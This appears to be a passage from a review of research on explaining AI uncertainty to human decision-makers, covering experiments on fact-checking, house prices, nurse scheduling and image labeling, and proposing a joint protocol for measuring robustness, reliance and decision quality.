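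A two-sided explanation also doesn't measure uncertainty, because the language model has to argue against every answer, even ones that are almost certainly right. With a very accurate system, this could create more needless doubt than useful caution. A developer could show the counterargument only when a tested uncertainty estimate is high, but this experiment did not include that.

### Explain the uncertainty or the answer

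A more direct approach is to tell people why the model is unsure. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people each looked at eight claims from fact-checking websites. They saw the AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage and, if they clicked, two documents the AI had used. They then chose between using the verdict, which was wrong for half of the claims, and doing more research.

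One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the certainty, and a third saw only the verdict and certainty restated. For example, one claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as was used to build it. The AI judged this claim false with 31% certainty. The explanation of the certainty was an uncertainty attribution in words. It quoted one passage that contradicted the claim and raised the certainty, and two that agreed with the claim's wording and lowered the certainty.

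| | Explanation of the uncertainty | Explanation of the verdict | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Difference (points) | 39 | 37 | 37 |
| People who opened all the evidence documents | 55% | 57% | 83% |

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the verdicts, how confident they were or how much they trusted the system. The team had hypothesised that explaining the uncertainty would be more useful and reduce reliance on wrong verdicts. The experiment had enough people to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one.

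The evidence documents may have hidden a benefit of the explanations, because people without an explanation were more likely to open all the documents, which probably made up for not having one. The certainty score may also have confused people. Warren and colleagues calculated it from the entropy of the model's output, so a score of 31% doesn't mean the verdict has a 31% chance of being right. If the score is one minus the entropy in bits, the model gave that verdict a probability of about 82%. But someone who reads "false, with 31% certainty" could easily conclude that the claim is probably true. Explaining a number is unlikely to help people who have misunderstood what it means, and some participants did find the explanations contradictory and confusing.

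The explanations in the experiment were also tidier than a working system's would be, because the researchers edited them for structure and length and added missing information. The experiment is part of Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching the model's decision process. This warning also applies to explanations of uncertainty.

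### Give a range instead of a single value

Giving a range can also make an explanation less falsely precise. For a house price, an ordinary counterfactual might be that the model would predict a higher price if the living area were 95 square metres. An interval counterfactual would give a range, such as 95 to 110 square metres (these numbers are invented). Many values in the range would change the prediction, so a person does not have to hit one target exactly. The range does not show whether the prediction would still change after the model is retrained.

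Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared the two in an experiment with 236 people. Participants received interval counterfactuals, point counterfactuals, feature importance scores or no explanation. They went through three stages:

1. They estimated house prices after seeing ten features, the AI's prediction and any explanation.
2. They estimated both the price and the AI's prediction from the features alone.
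3. They chose whether they or the AI should set the price.

In the first stage, only the interval group had significantly smaller errors than the group without an explanation. Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the explanation types, although they describe this result as clear superiority over the other explanations. The regression coefficients were about −0.16 for intervals and −0.12 for points. The p-value of 0.079 for points implies a standard error of about 0.07, so the 0.04 gap between the coefficients could easily be due to chance.

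The second stage showed no differences between the groups. Interval explanations may have helped people use the prediction they were shown, but did not measurably help them learn how the model behaves.

In the third stage, people who had seen interval explanations let the AI set the price significantly more often than the control group did. The estimated odds ratio, about 54, is surprisingly large, perhaps because many people made the same choice almost every time. People who relied on themselves tended to make larger errors, so relying more on the AI probably helped in this task.

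When the researchers hid three of the ten features, all the groups chose the AI more than half of the time, and their reliance no longer differed significantly. People may have turned to the AI because they lacked information, whatever explanation they had seen. Interval explanations may therefore affect reliance differently when test results are missing.

### Show or shrink uncertain attributions

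In an early study, *Show or Suppress?*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) looked at uncertain measurements rather than uncertain models. To use invented numbers, a feature with a weight of 2 and a value of 5 ± 1 has an attribution of 10 ± 2. One display shows this spread around each attribution bar. For another, they penalize reliance on uncertain inputs when fitting the LIME surrogate, which shrinks the attributions of uncertain features and moves some of the weight to features with more certain values.

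In their wine example, the alcohol reading was uncertain by one percentage point. Shrinking reduced alcohol's attribution from 2.5 to 1.3, while sulphur dioxide's rose from 0.9 to 1.4. Users could switch back to the original attributions.

Wang and colleagues tested these displays in simulations, interviews and a controlled experiment. Showing the uncertainty helped people understand the system, but they took longer and did not make better decisions. Shrinking the uncertain attributions improved decisions and increased trust and confidence.

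That result is encouraging, but shrinking can hide information a user needs. Although it is meant to make the explanation match the model better on average across the values the measurement might really have, it may understate what drove the prediction for the value the model actually used. If a hospital recorded asthma unreliably, shrinking could reduce the strange negative attribution that made the pneumonia score suspicious, and users would then be wrong to trust the score more. The team also proposes training the model to depend less on uncertain inputs, which avoids this mismatch because the prediction changes along with the explanation.

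Professionals can have trouble with uncertainty displays too. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) built a prototype that forecast care demand and staff absences and suggested changes to the shift plan. The forecasts had 95% prediction intervals, and the suggestions had short reasons such as "reduction of overstaffing". Nurses and shift planners tried different versions while wearing eye-tracking glasses and thinking aloud.

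The intervals made participants less confident in their decisions, and participants often misread them. They liked the explanations, but these did not significantly change their confidence or whether they accepted the advice. The study was small, so it could have missed a real effect. The lower confidence may have been appropriate, since a planner who sees only one forecast line can easily be too sure of it. The researchers drew the intervals by hand to suit the tasks, so the study cannot show how much confidence real forecasts would have deserved.

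Other displays show uncertainty across a whole dataset. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) asked 196 people to imagine choosing an image classifier for a company. One group of 96 saw only accuracy figures. The other 100 also saw a map of the dataset that marked where each model was uncertain, along with examples of certain and uncertain images.

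The people with maps compared two equally accurate models. One was uncertain about badly written digits, which is sensible, and the other was uncertain about clear ones. But the first model also had far fewer uncertain images, so a preference for it would not show whether people had judged the examples or just the amount of uncertainty. The outcomes were ratings of qualities such as trustworthiness and satisfaction, which can show whether people like such a map but not whether it would help them decide when to accept an individual prediction.

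### Why the results are mixed

Mental load may explain these results. Uncertainty gives people more to read, which fits the extra time in the 2021 study and the misread intervals in the nursing study. Format also seems to matter. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a skin cancer screening experiment by Cao and colleagues in which showing uncertainty as frequencies helped people adjust their reliance. Length alone does not predict the results, since people in the experiment on exam problems did at least as well with full reasoning traces as with summaries.

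A second possibility is that people take any sign of uncertainty as evidence that the system is incompetent, and so accept fewer of its answers, whether right or wrong. In the fact-checking experiment, people accepted both right and wrong answers less often when the explanation covered the uncertainty instead of the verdict, but the differences were not significant and trust did not fall. On the visual puzzles, people who saw probabilities gave the system the highest average trust rating of the three groups that rated it. These results give little support to this possibility, though it may apply to other displays.

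The best-supported explanation is that people need some knowledge of their own to act on a warning. In the 2024 meta-analysis, the combination beat the better of the two when people alone were better than the AI ($g=0.46$) and fell short of it when the AI was better ($g=-0.54$). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for different tasks:

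| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who can recognise a bird can tell when the AI has it wrong, but people who cannot spot a fake review have no better judgement of their own to use instead. The house-price experiment by Guo, Wu and colleagues is consistent with this, since highlighting what people did not know helped more than ordinary SHAP values. However, the meta-analysis only compares different experiments, and none of the studies of uncertain explanations varied both people's knowledge and the display.

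### Choose what to display

Most of the resulting advice rests on a single study:

| Display choice | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Judge displays by decisions, not by confidence or trust | Cohen and colleagues, plus the earlier studies of prescribing and of rain and loan forecasts | Several studies |
| Check that users understand an interval or score before explaining it | Rollwagen and colleagues, with comments from participants in Warren and colleagues | Two studies, neither of which tested a remedy fully |
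| Put the underlying evidence beside the answer | Warren and colleagues | One study, and every group had the evidence, so its benefit is untested |
| Give written reasoning when people can check each step | Cohen and colleagues | One experiment, with no such benefit on visual puzzles |
| Add arguments against the answer when wrong acceptance is costly | Palod and colleagues | One study, with differences that could be due to chance |
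| Use ranges in counterfactuals | Röber and colleagues | One study, with no significant advantage over single values |
| Shrink uncertain attributions, but keep the originals visible | Wang and colleagues | One study for shrinking; keeping the originals visible is a precaution |

No participants in these experiments saw how feature attributions vary across plausible models. Omitting the ranking when models disagree, or showing only features whose attributions have the same sign in nearly all models, makes sense mathematically, but these experiments did not test whether either approach helps people make decisions.

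For the pneumonia patient in whose case the five models disagreed about asthma, a cautious first version could replace "asthma: −2 ± 2.5" with "the models disagree about whether asthma raises or lowers this risk". It could also let the doctor open similar patients' records to see how hospitals had treated them. If the records showed nearly all the asthmatics had gone to intensive care, the doctor would have a reason to distrust the low score even if all five models agreed.

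## Evaluate robustness and decision quality together

Most tests so far cover only one stage at a time. Stability tests disturb the input or the model but involve no people, and most experiments with people use ordinary cases and a single model. A display could do well in both and still lead to bad decisions at a new hospital where the predictions are worse but doctors follow them as often as before.

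In *Concerning Uncertainty*, Löfström, Löfström and colleagues (2026) survey methods that build uncertainty into explanations, and call for a framework that jointly measures calibration, robustness and the effect on people's decisions. They found evaluation fragmented and largely centred on models. Most of the papers judge explanations by the model's accuracy or by stability statistics, and few involve users. The survey lists standardised protocols as a direction for future research, along with formal guarantees, user studies and better ways to split uncertainty into its parts, but it does not propose a protocol itself.

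The survey covers 46 papers from a search of two databases in April 2025. The search found 184 papers, and the team read 79 in full. They report excluding 32, which would leave 47, but their table lists 46. In 10 of the 46, the type of uncertainty was unclear or unspecified.

The selection rules probably make the neglect of users look worse than it is. The team excluded preprints and kept a paper only if it built measured uncertainty into the explanation itself. That rules out most experiments on confidence scores and prediction sets, which make up much of the research with people. The finding applies to research on uncertain explanations, not to all research on uncertainty in AI advice.

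Löfström and colleagues also call counterfactual and conformal approaches especially promising. Members of the team wrote five of the 46 papers surveyed, including several on their own method, Calibrated Explanations. The recommendation may be right, but it is based on the methods' properties, since the survey does not compare their results.

### Improving one property can damage another

*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) gives a good reason to measure everything together. It covers fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty quantification, and for each of the ten pairs it includes examples of how improving either property can harm the other.

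Adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately disturbed inputs to make it more robust, can enlarge its prediction sets even for undisturbed cases, and larger sets help people less. Giving every group of patients the same coverage can have a similar effect, because the groups that had poor coverage then get larger sets. A change meant to treat groups equally could therefore widen the gap in how accurately doctors diagnose them.

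Cresswell deliberately looked for harmful interactions and acknowledges that helpful ones exist. Finding an example in every direction shows that harm is possible, but not how often it occurs or how large it is, so the claim that such interactions are pervasive needs more evidence. The practical advice to agree on priorities before building the system, and to measure the other properties again after changing one, is still sound. Decision quality is not among the five properties, although the example of equal coverage shows why it should be.

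Reporting standards have the same gap. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions, but none of the items covers what people decided. The checklist covers the model and the output being explained, the definition of a feature, the baseline, the treatment of absent features and the sampling design. It also covers the method's mathematical guarantees, its seeds and sampling error, the results of randomisation tests, measures of faithfulness and stability, and known failure modes.

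A study can also satisfy the checklist's uncertainty item without mentioning model uncertainty. In the paper's example of a credit model, the entry for this item is "exact computation; no sampling error". That is correct for TreeSHAP, which calculates SHAP values for decision trees exactly, but a retrained model could still give the applicant different reasons. The example also reports a faithfulness score but omits the stability score that the checklist requires.

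### Give participants a problem they can solve

An experiment can show that people decide badly only if they had enough information to decide well. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) therefore require that a rational agent with the participants' information be able to work out the best action. So participants need to know the available actions, the possible states, how the scoring works, and enough about how often each signal occurs with each state.

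Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, the researchers concluded that people's decisions were flawed, but only 10 of those 39 (26%) had, in at least one condition, given participants enough information to identify the best decision.

In one example experiment, people see details of a flight and a predicted delay, then decide whether to book. If they do not know how bad a delay would be for them, a cautious person might reject every doubtful flight while someone else books nearly all of them. Both may be acting sensibly for the goal they assumed, so the researchers cannot tell whether the choices differ because people assumed different goals or because someone misread the display. Participants also need to know roughly how often such predictions are right, which they could learn from a sample of past flights with predictions and outcomes.

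The scoring should reward participants for deciding well given what they knew, rather than for getting lucky. Taking an umbrella when rain is likely is a good decision even if the day stays dry. Researchers should use the same rule to judge participants' decisions and to set their pay.

Distribution shift makes the requirement harder to meet. If participants study past cases from one hospital and then judge patients from another without knowing it, even a rational agent would use the wrong probabilities. Researchers need to decide in advance whether they are testing how participants act on a known shift or whether the display helps participants notice an unknown one.

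### A protocol for joint evaluation

The protocol below combines the proposals above with the tests from earlier stages of the work, and it has not itself been tried.

1. Write down the actions, states and utilities, and explain the scoring to participants.
2. Choose the displays. Include a group with no AI and a group with the prediction alone, so that the results separate the value of the prediction from the value of the explanation.
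3. Choose the disturbances and their severity before seeing any results. These could be input noise the size of real measurement error, several retrained models, and cases from another hospital or a later year.
4. Measure calibration, coverage, faithfulness and stability under each disturbance, on the same cases that people will see.
5. Assign people to displays at random, and give each person cases from every condition.
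6. Record each person's own decision, then show the display and record the final decision.
7. Calculate the average utility for every combination of display and disturbance, with a margin of error.
8. Recompute the rational benchmark for each disturbance.
9. Weight the results by how often each disturbance is likely to occur, and show how the preferred display changes with those weights.

Testing four displays under four conditions (undisturbed, noisy, retrained and shifted) already takes 16 cells. Researchers can save money by dropping displays that fail step 4. They can also calculate the value of information for each condition before recruiting anyone, and drop conditions where it is tiny.

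The mix of cases matters too. If three quarters of the cases are disturbed, participants may learn to distrust the AI more than doctors would in a hospital where disturbances are rare. Researchers could begin with a long run of ordinary cases, or check whether participants' reliance on the AI changes during the session.

A shift also has to change whatever hides the model's error. Testing the pneumonia model at a second hospital would not expose the asthma error if that hospital also sends asthmatics to intensive care. Sending such patients home to see what happens would be unethical, so the researchers would need records from places that treat them differently, or written cases for which lung specialists agree on the right action.

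### Recompute the benchmark for each disturbance

If people's scores fall under a disturbance, the display may have failed or the cases may have become harder. The rational benchmark helps to distinguish these two causes, but each disturbance affects the benchmark differently.

| Disturbance | Effect on the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Noise added to the inputs | It falls or stays the same, because noise cannot add information |
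| Retrained model | It stays the same for an agent who sees every feature the models use, because the cases and outcomes have not changed |
| Distribution shift | It can rise or fall, because the same signals may now go with different outcomes |

In the biopsy example, waiting was worth 0.5, and the best policy was to biopsy only the half of the flagged patients with high scores, whose chance of disease was 0.9. Suppose the hospital starts receiving patients from elsewhere, and the chance of disease in the high-scoring group falls to 0.4.

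| Situation | Average utility |
|---|---|
| Original patients, best policy | 0.70 |
| New patients, old policy | 0.45 |
| New patients, best policy (wait with everyone) | 0.50 |

A doctor who keeps to the old policy scores 0.45, which seems to be 0.25 short of the benchmark if we use the original one, but is only 0.05 short of the correct one. If nothing told the doctor about the shift, a rational agent with the same information would also have scored 0.45. The 0.05 is then the value of a warning that the patients have changed. It makes sense to report two benchmarks for shifted cases, one for an agent who knows about the shift and one for an agent who knows only what participants knew.

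### Wrong reliance and poor discrimination

People can lose utility because they follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or because they follow it in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these two losses. They define a person's reliance level $\gamma$ as the share of disagreements in which the final decision follows the AI:

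$$\gamma=P(\text{final decision}=\text{AI's answer}\mid\text{AI's answer}\neq\text{person's first answer})$$

They then compare four scores:

- The baseline $R_\varnothing$ comes from always following the AI or always keeping the person's first answer, whichever is better.
- The benchmark $R$ comes from making the best choice between those two answers in each case.
- The constrained benchmark $R^m(\gamma)$ comes from choosing as well as possible while following the AI exactly as often as people did.
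- The behavioural score $B$ is what people actually achieved.

With $\Delta=R-R_\varnothing$, the losses are:

$$\text{reliance loss}=\frac{R-R^m(\gamma)}{\Delta},\qquad \text{discrimination loss}=\frac{R^m(\gamma)-B}{\Delta}$$

Suppose doctors and an AI system disagree about 100 yes-or-no diagnoses. The AI is right in 80% of these cases when the patient is typical, but in only 30% when the patient is unusual. The doctors don't distinguish between the two kinds of patient and follow the AI 80% of the time. After a distribution shift, most of the disagreements are about unusual patients.

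| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements: typical, unusual | 60, 40 | 20, 80 |
| Baseline, right decisions | 60 (always follow the AI) | 60 (always keep the doctor's answer) |
| Benchmark | 76 | 72 |
| Best possible when following the AI 80% of the time | 68 | 48 |
| Doctors | 56 | 44 |
| Reliance loss | 8/16 = 0.50 | 24/12 = 2.00 |
| Discrimination loss | 12/16 = 0.75 | 4/12 = 0.33 |

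Before the shift, the doctors' losses come mainly from being unable to tell which advice to follow. After it, although the doctors behave in exactly the same way, their losses come mainly from following the AI far too often.

The shift also changes the remedy. Before the shift, the best reliance level is 60%. A general warning that lowered the doctors' reliance to that level, without helping them tell the patients apart, would remove the reliance loss but reduce their right decisions from 56 to 52. After the shift, the best level is 20%, and a warning that achieved it would raise their right decisions from 44 to 56. Researchers who tested only ordinary cases would reject a warning that the doctors badly need at the new hospital.

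Guo and colleagues applied the split to published experiments. In one of these, Bansal and colleagues had people answer law school admission questions with AI advice, and suspected that explanations had made them rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people relied on the advice too much on average, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the shortfall came from following the advice on the wrong questions.

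In Lai and Tan's experiment on deceptive hotel reviews, people who were told the model's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than people who were shown heatmaps, and a similar reliance loss. The same reanalysis shows that the benchmark was barely above the AI's score alone, so this task was poorly suited to testing whether human-AI teams can beat the AI.

One limitation of these results is that the main estimates do not group similar cases, which inflates the benchmark and probably the discrimination loss, although Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions held when they did group them. Another is that the benchmark allows only the person's first answer or the AI's. When the task is to estimate a number, people can average the two answers and sometimes beat the benchmark. For example, if a doctor says 40%, the AI says 80% and the true risk is 60%, the average is exactly right.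 Such tasks need a benchmark that allows any answer.

The split also requires people to answer before they see the advice, which many real systems do not require. In a task about the risk of re-arrest, Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between this order and showing the advice immediately. But Guo and colleagues calculate that the baselines and benchmarks differed between the two groups, so similar accuracy does not show that the order made no difference.

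### Two systems and one crossover

The figures in this comparison are also invented. People make decisions with system A or system B, on normal cases and on cases from a new hospital. Everyone sees the full set of features, so the same benchmark applies to both systems.

| | Normal cases | Shifted cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rational benchmark | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Decisions with system A | 0.70 | 0.56 |
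| Decisions with system B | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Stability of A's explanations (rank agreement after retraining) | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Stability of B's explanations | 0.88 | 0.75 |

If a share $s$ of cases are shifted, the average utilities are:

$$U_A=0.70-0.14s,\qquad U_B=0.67-0.04s$$

A and B score the same when $0.03=0.10s$, so A is better only if fewer than 30% of cases are shifted. A leads by 0.686 to 0.666 when 10% of cases are shifted, but B leads by 0.65 to 0.63 when half are. A hospital that can't estimate the share of shifted cases might prefer B, which has the higher worst score and the smaller maximum regret (0.03, against 0.07 for A).

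The benchmark shows how far decisions fall below the best achievable score, which the raw scores alone don't show. Decisions with B get worse after the shift, but their shortfall shrinks from 0.13 to 0.05. With A, the shortfall grows from 0.10 to 0.12.

In the shifted cases, A's explanations are more stable than B's, but doctors make better decisions with B. This could happen if every retrained version of A relies on the same strong feature, which no longer predicts the outcome at the new hospital. A's explanations would stay the same, and doctors would keep following them. The retrained versions of B might disagree about the unfamiliar patients, so its display would show no firm ranking and doctors would use their own judgement. A purchasing committee that saw only the stability scores would choose A for the new hospital, where it does worse than B.

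The 30% crossover is only as reliable as the four scores used to calculate it. If their errors are independent, with a standard error of 0.02 each, the data are consistent with a crossover anywhere from 0% to about 73%. At 0%, A would have no advantage even on normal cases.

### Interactions need large samples

The comparison between A and B depends on an interaction, which is how much the difference between two displays changes from one condition to another. Interactions are harder to detect than overall differences. Suppose $N$ people are spread equally over the four cells, each person sees one display in one condition, and people's average scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The overall difference between the displays compares two halves of the sample. The interaction combines four averages, each from a quarter of the sample:

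$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{main effect})=2\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}=\frac{4\sigma^2}{N},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\text{interaction})=4\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{N/4}=\frac{16\sigma^2}{N}$$

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of a main effect, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes four times as many people. If the standard deviation is 0.2, a study needs about 125 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a main effect of 0.10 at the 5% level, and about 500 to detect an interaction of 0.10. An interaction of 0.05 would require about 2,000.

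Showing each person both normal and shifted cases reduces the number of people needed, because differences between people partly cancel out. If people's average scores in the two conditions correlate at 0.5 and are as precise as before, about 125 people are enough to detect an interaction of 0.10, though each person has to judge twice as many cases.

Small studies can be misleading here even if they find no significant interaction. With the two conditions weighted equally, A averages 0.63 and B averages 0.65, so they look nearly tied even though they differ by 0.07 on shifted cases.

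### Experiments that already combine display and shift

The best example of such an interaction comes from a study of prediction sets. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, asked 600 people to label photographs from 1,000 possible categories. One group of 150 got no predictions. The other three groups, also of 150, got either the model's top answer with its confidence, its top ten answers with their confidence, or a conformal prediction set. Each person labelled four normal images and 12 that the researchers had corrupted with blur, snow or frost, and earned $0.25 for each correct label.

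The figures in the table describe the images and the model, before anyone used the displays. Each row combines 20 images.

| Images | Top answer right | Right answer in the top ten | Right answer in the set | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, easy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 11 |
| Normal, hard | 45% | 95% | 90% | 30 |
| Corrupted, easy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17 |
| Corrupted, hard | 5% | 40% | 90% | 60 |

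People were less accurate with prediction sets than with the model's top answers on normal images, but more accurate with the sets on corrupted images, especially when the sets were small. An experiment with only one kind of image would have missed this reversal. Participants did not seem to notice how much their display helped, since they offered to pay about the same amount to use it again whichever display they had.

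The sets' advantage on corrupted images may come partly from their length. For the hard ones, the sets offered about 60 labels on average, so they had more chances than a list of ten to include the right answer. Comparing the sets with longer lists of a fixed length would show whether varying the size from image to image also helps.

The shift was also a mild test of the prediction sets. Corruption breaks exchangeability, so the coverage guarantee no longer applied. Even so, 95% of the sets for the selected corrupted images contained the right answer. Zhang and colleagues say that coverage was usually around 80% for other selections. A shift that made the model confidently wrong could produce small sets that omit the right answer, which would probably do much more harm.

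The mix of images was also artificial. The researchers used the correct labels to choose equal numbers of easy and hard images, and three quarters of the images each person saw were corrupted. The model's top answer was therefore right for about 58% of the images shown, compared with 82.5% for ordinary images. Participants could watch their earnings during the task and may have learned to rely on the model less than they would in normal use.

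Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, varied the explanation instead. They used two datasets on reoffending and one of short biographies, from which people guessed each person's profession. Some cases resembled the training data and others did not. For example, a model trained only on older defendants might assess younger ones. People saw either fixed explanations or interactive ones, which let them change the inputs and see how the prediction changed.

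On familiar cases, people using the AI tended to do worse than the AI alone in all three datasets. On unfamiliar cases the gap was smaller, and in the reoffending tasks people using the AI occasionally did slightly better. Liu and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to add something useful when the cases are unfamiliar.

However, the gap between the AI's accuracy and that of the people using it can shrink while their decisions get worse. Suppose the AI's accuracy falls from 80% to 65% after a shift, while the accuracy of people using it falls from 72% to 64% (invented numbers). The gap shrinks from 8 points to 1, although people now make more mistakes. Better evidence for the paper's conclusion comes from the reoffending tasks, where people accepted fewer wrong predictions when the cases were unfamiliar. In the profession task, though, people agreed with the AI more on unfamiliar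 cases than on familiar ones, so a shift does not reliably make people more cautious.

Interactive explanations did not improve decisions, but in both reoffending tasks people found the AI's help more useful with them. In an exploratory analysis, people with interactive explanations were more likely to focus on age and race and made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI.

Later studies have used only parts of this design. Cresswell's randomised trial of prediction sets did not vary the shift, and the house-price experiment on interval counterfactuals hid some of the features instead. The survey by Löfström and colleagues calls for joint evaluation, but its 46 papers include neither of the two experiments that varied shift, which would have been useful examples to follow.

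### A single score or a profile of measures

Someone eventually has to choose between systems, which is an argument for a single score. For a particular hospital, the natural score is expected utility, weighted by how often each kind of case occurs. Calibration, stability and other properties affect this score only as far as they change what people do. But a hospital with different patients, or one more concerned about needless biopsies, would need different weights. An average can also hide serious harm to a small group, and it doesn't show developers what to fix.

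A single score that combines different kinds of measures is harder to defend. An equal-weight average of utility and stability on the shifted cases gives A 0.745 and B 0.69, so A scores higher even though its decisions are worse. The equal weights treat 0.1 of rank agreement as worth 0.1 of utility, and nothing about the decision justifies that.

Cresswell prefers to keep the properties separate and look for the Pareto frontier, the set of systems that no other system beats on one measure without doing worse on another. This avoids arbitrary weights but often leaves too many systems to choose from. If only two systems were compared, and each of eight independent measures was equally likely to favour either one, both would be on the frontier more than 99% of the time.

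It seems best to use utility in each condition as the main result and the other measures to explain it. A hospital can then apply its own weights, and developers can see whether low utility comes from poor calibration, unstable explanations or people following the wrong advice. Some measures may still need a fixed minimum, such as coverage for a group of patients for whom a missed diagnosis would be especially dangerous.

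### What to report

This list is a synthesis too. It extends the attribution checklist to people and disturbances.

1. The actions, states and utilities, and what participants knew about them.
2. The model, its training data and the exact output that the explanation describes.
3. The explanation settings, including the definition of a feature, the baseline, the treatment of absent features, the number of perturbations and the seeds.
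4. What each error bar covers, such as retrained models, resampled patients or repeated runs, and what it leaves out.
5. The type and severity of each disturbance, its share of the cases in the experiment and its likely share in use.
6. Calibration, coverage and set size under each disturbance, overall and for important groups.
7. Faithfulness and stability under each disturbance, with random explanations for comparison.
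8. Average utility, with a margin of error, for people alone, the AI alone and each display under each disturbance.
9. The baseline and benchmark for each disturbance, including whether the rational agent knows about the shift.
10. How often people accepted right and wrong advice, with the reliance and discrimination losses. If $\Delta$ is close to zero, report the losses in units of utility, because dividing by it would exaggerate them.
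11. The number of people and distinct cases in each cell, and the smallest interaction that the experiment could reliably detect.
12. How often the system withheld an explanation, by group.
13. The share of disturbed cases at which the preferred system changes, with its margin of error.
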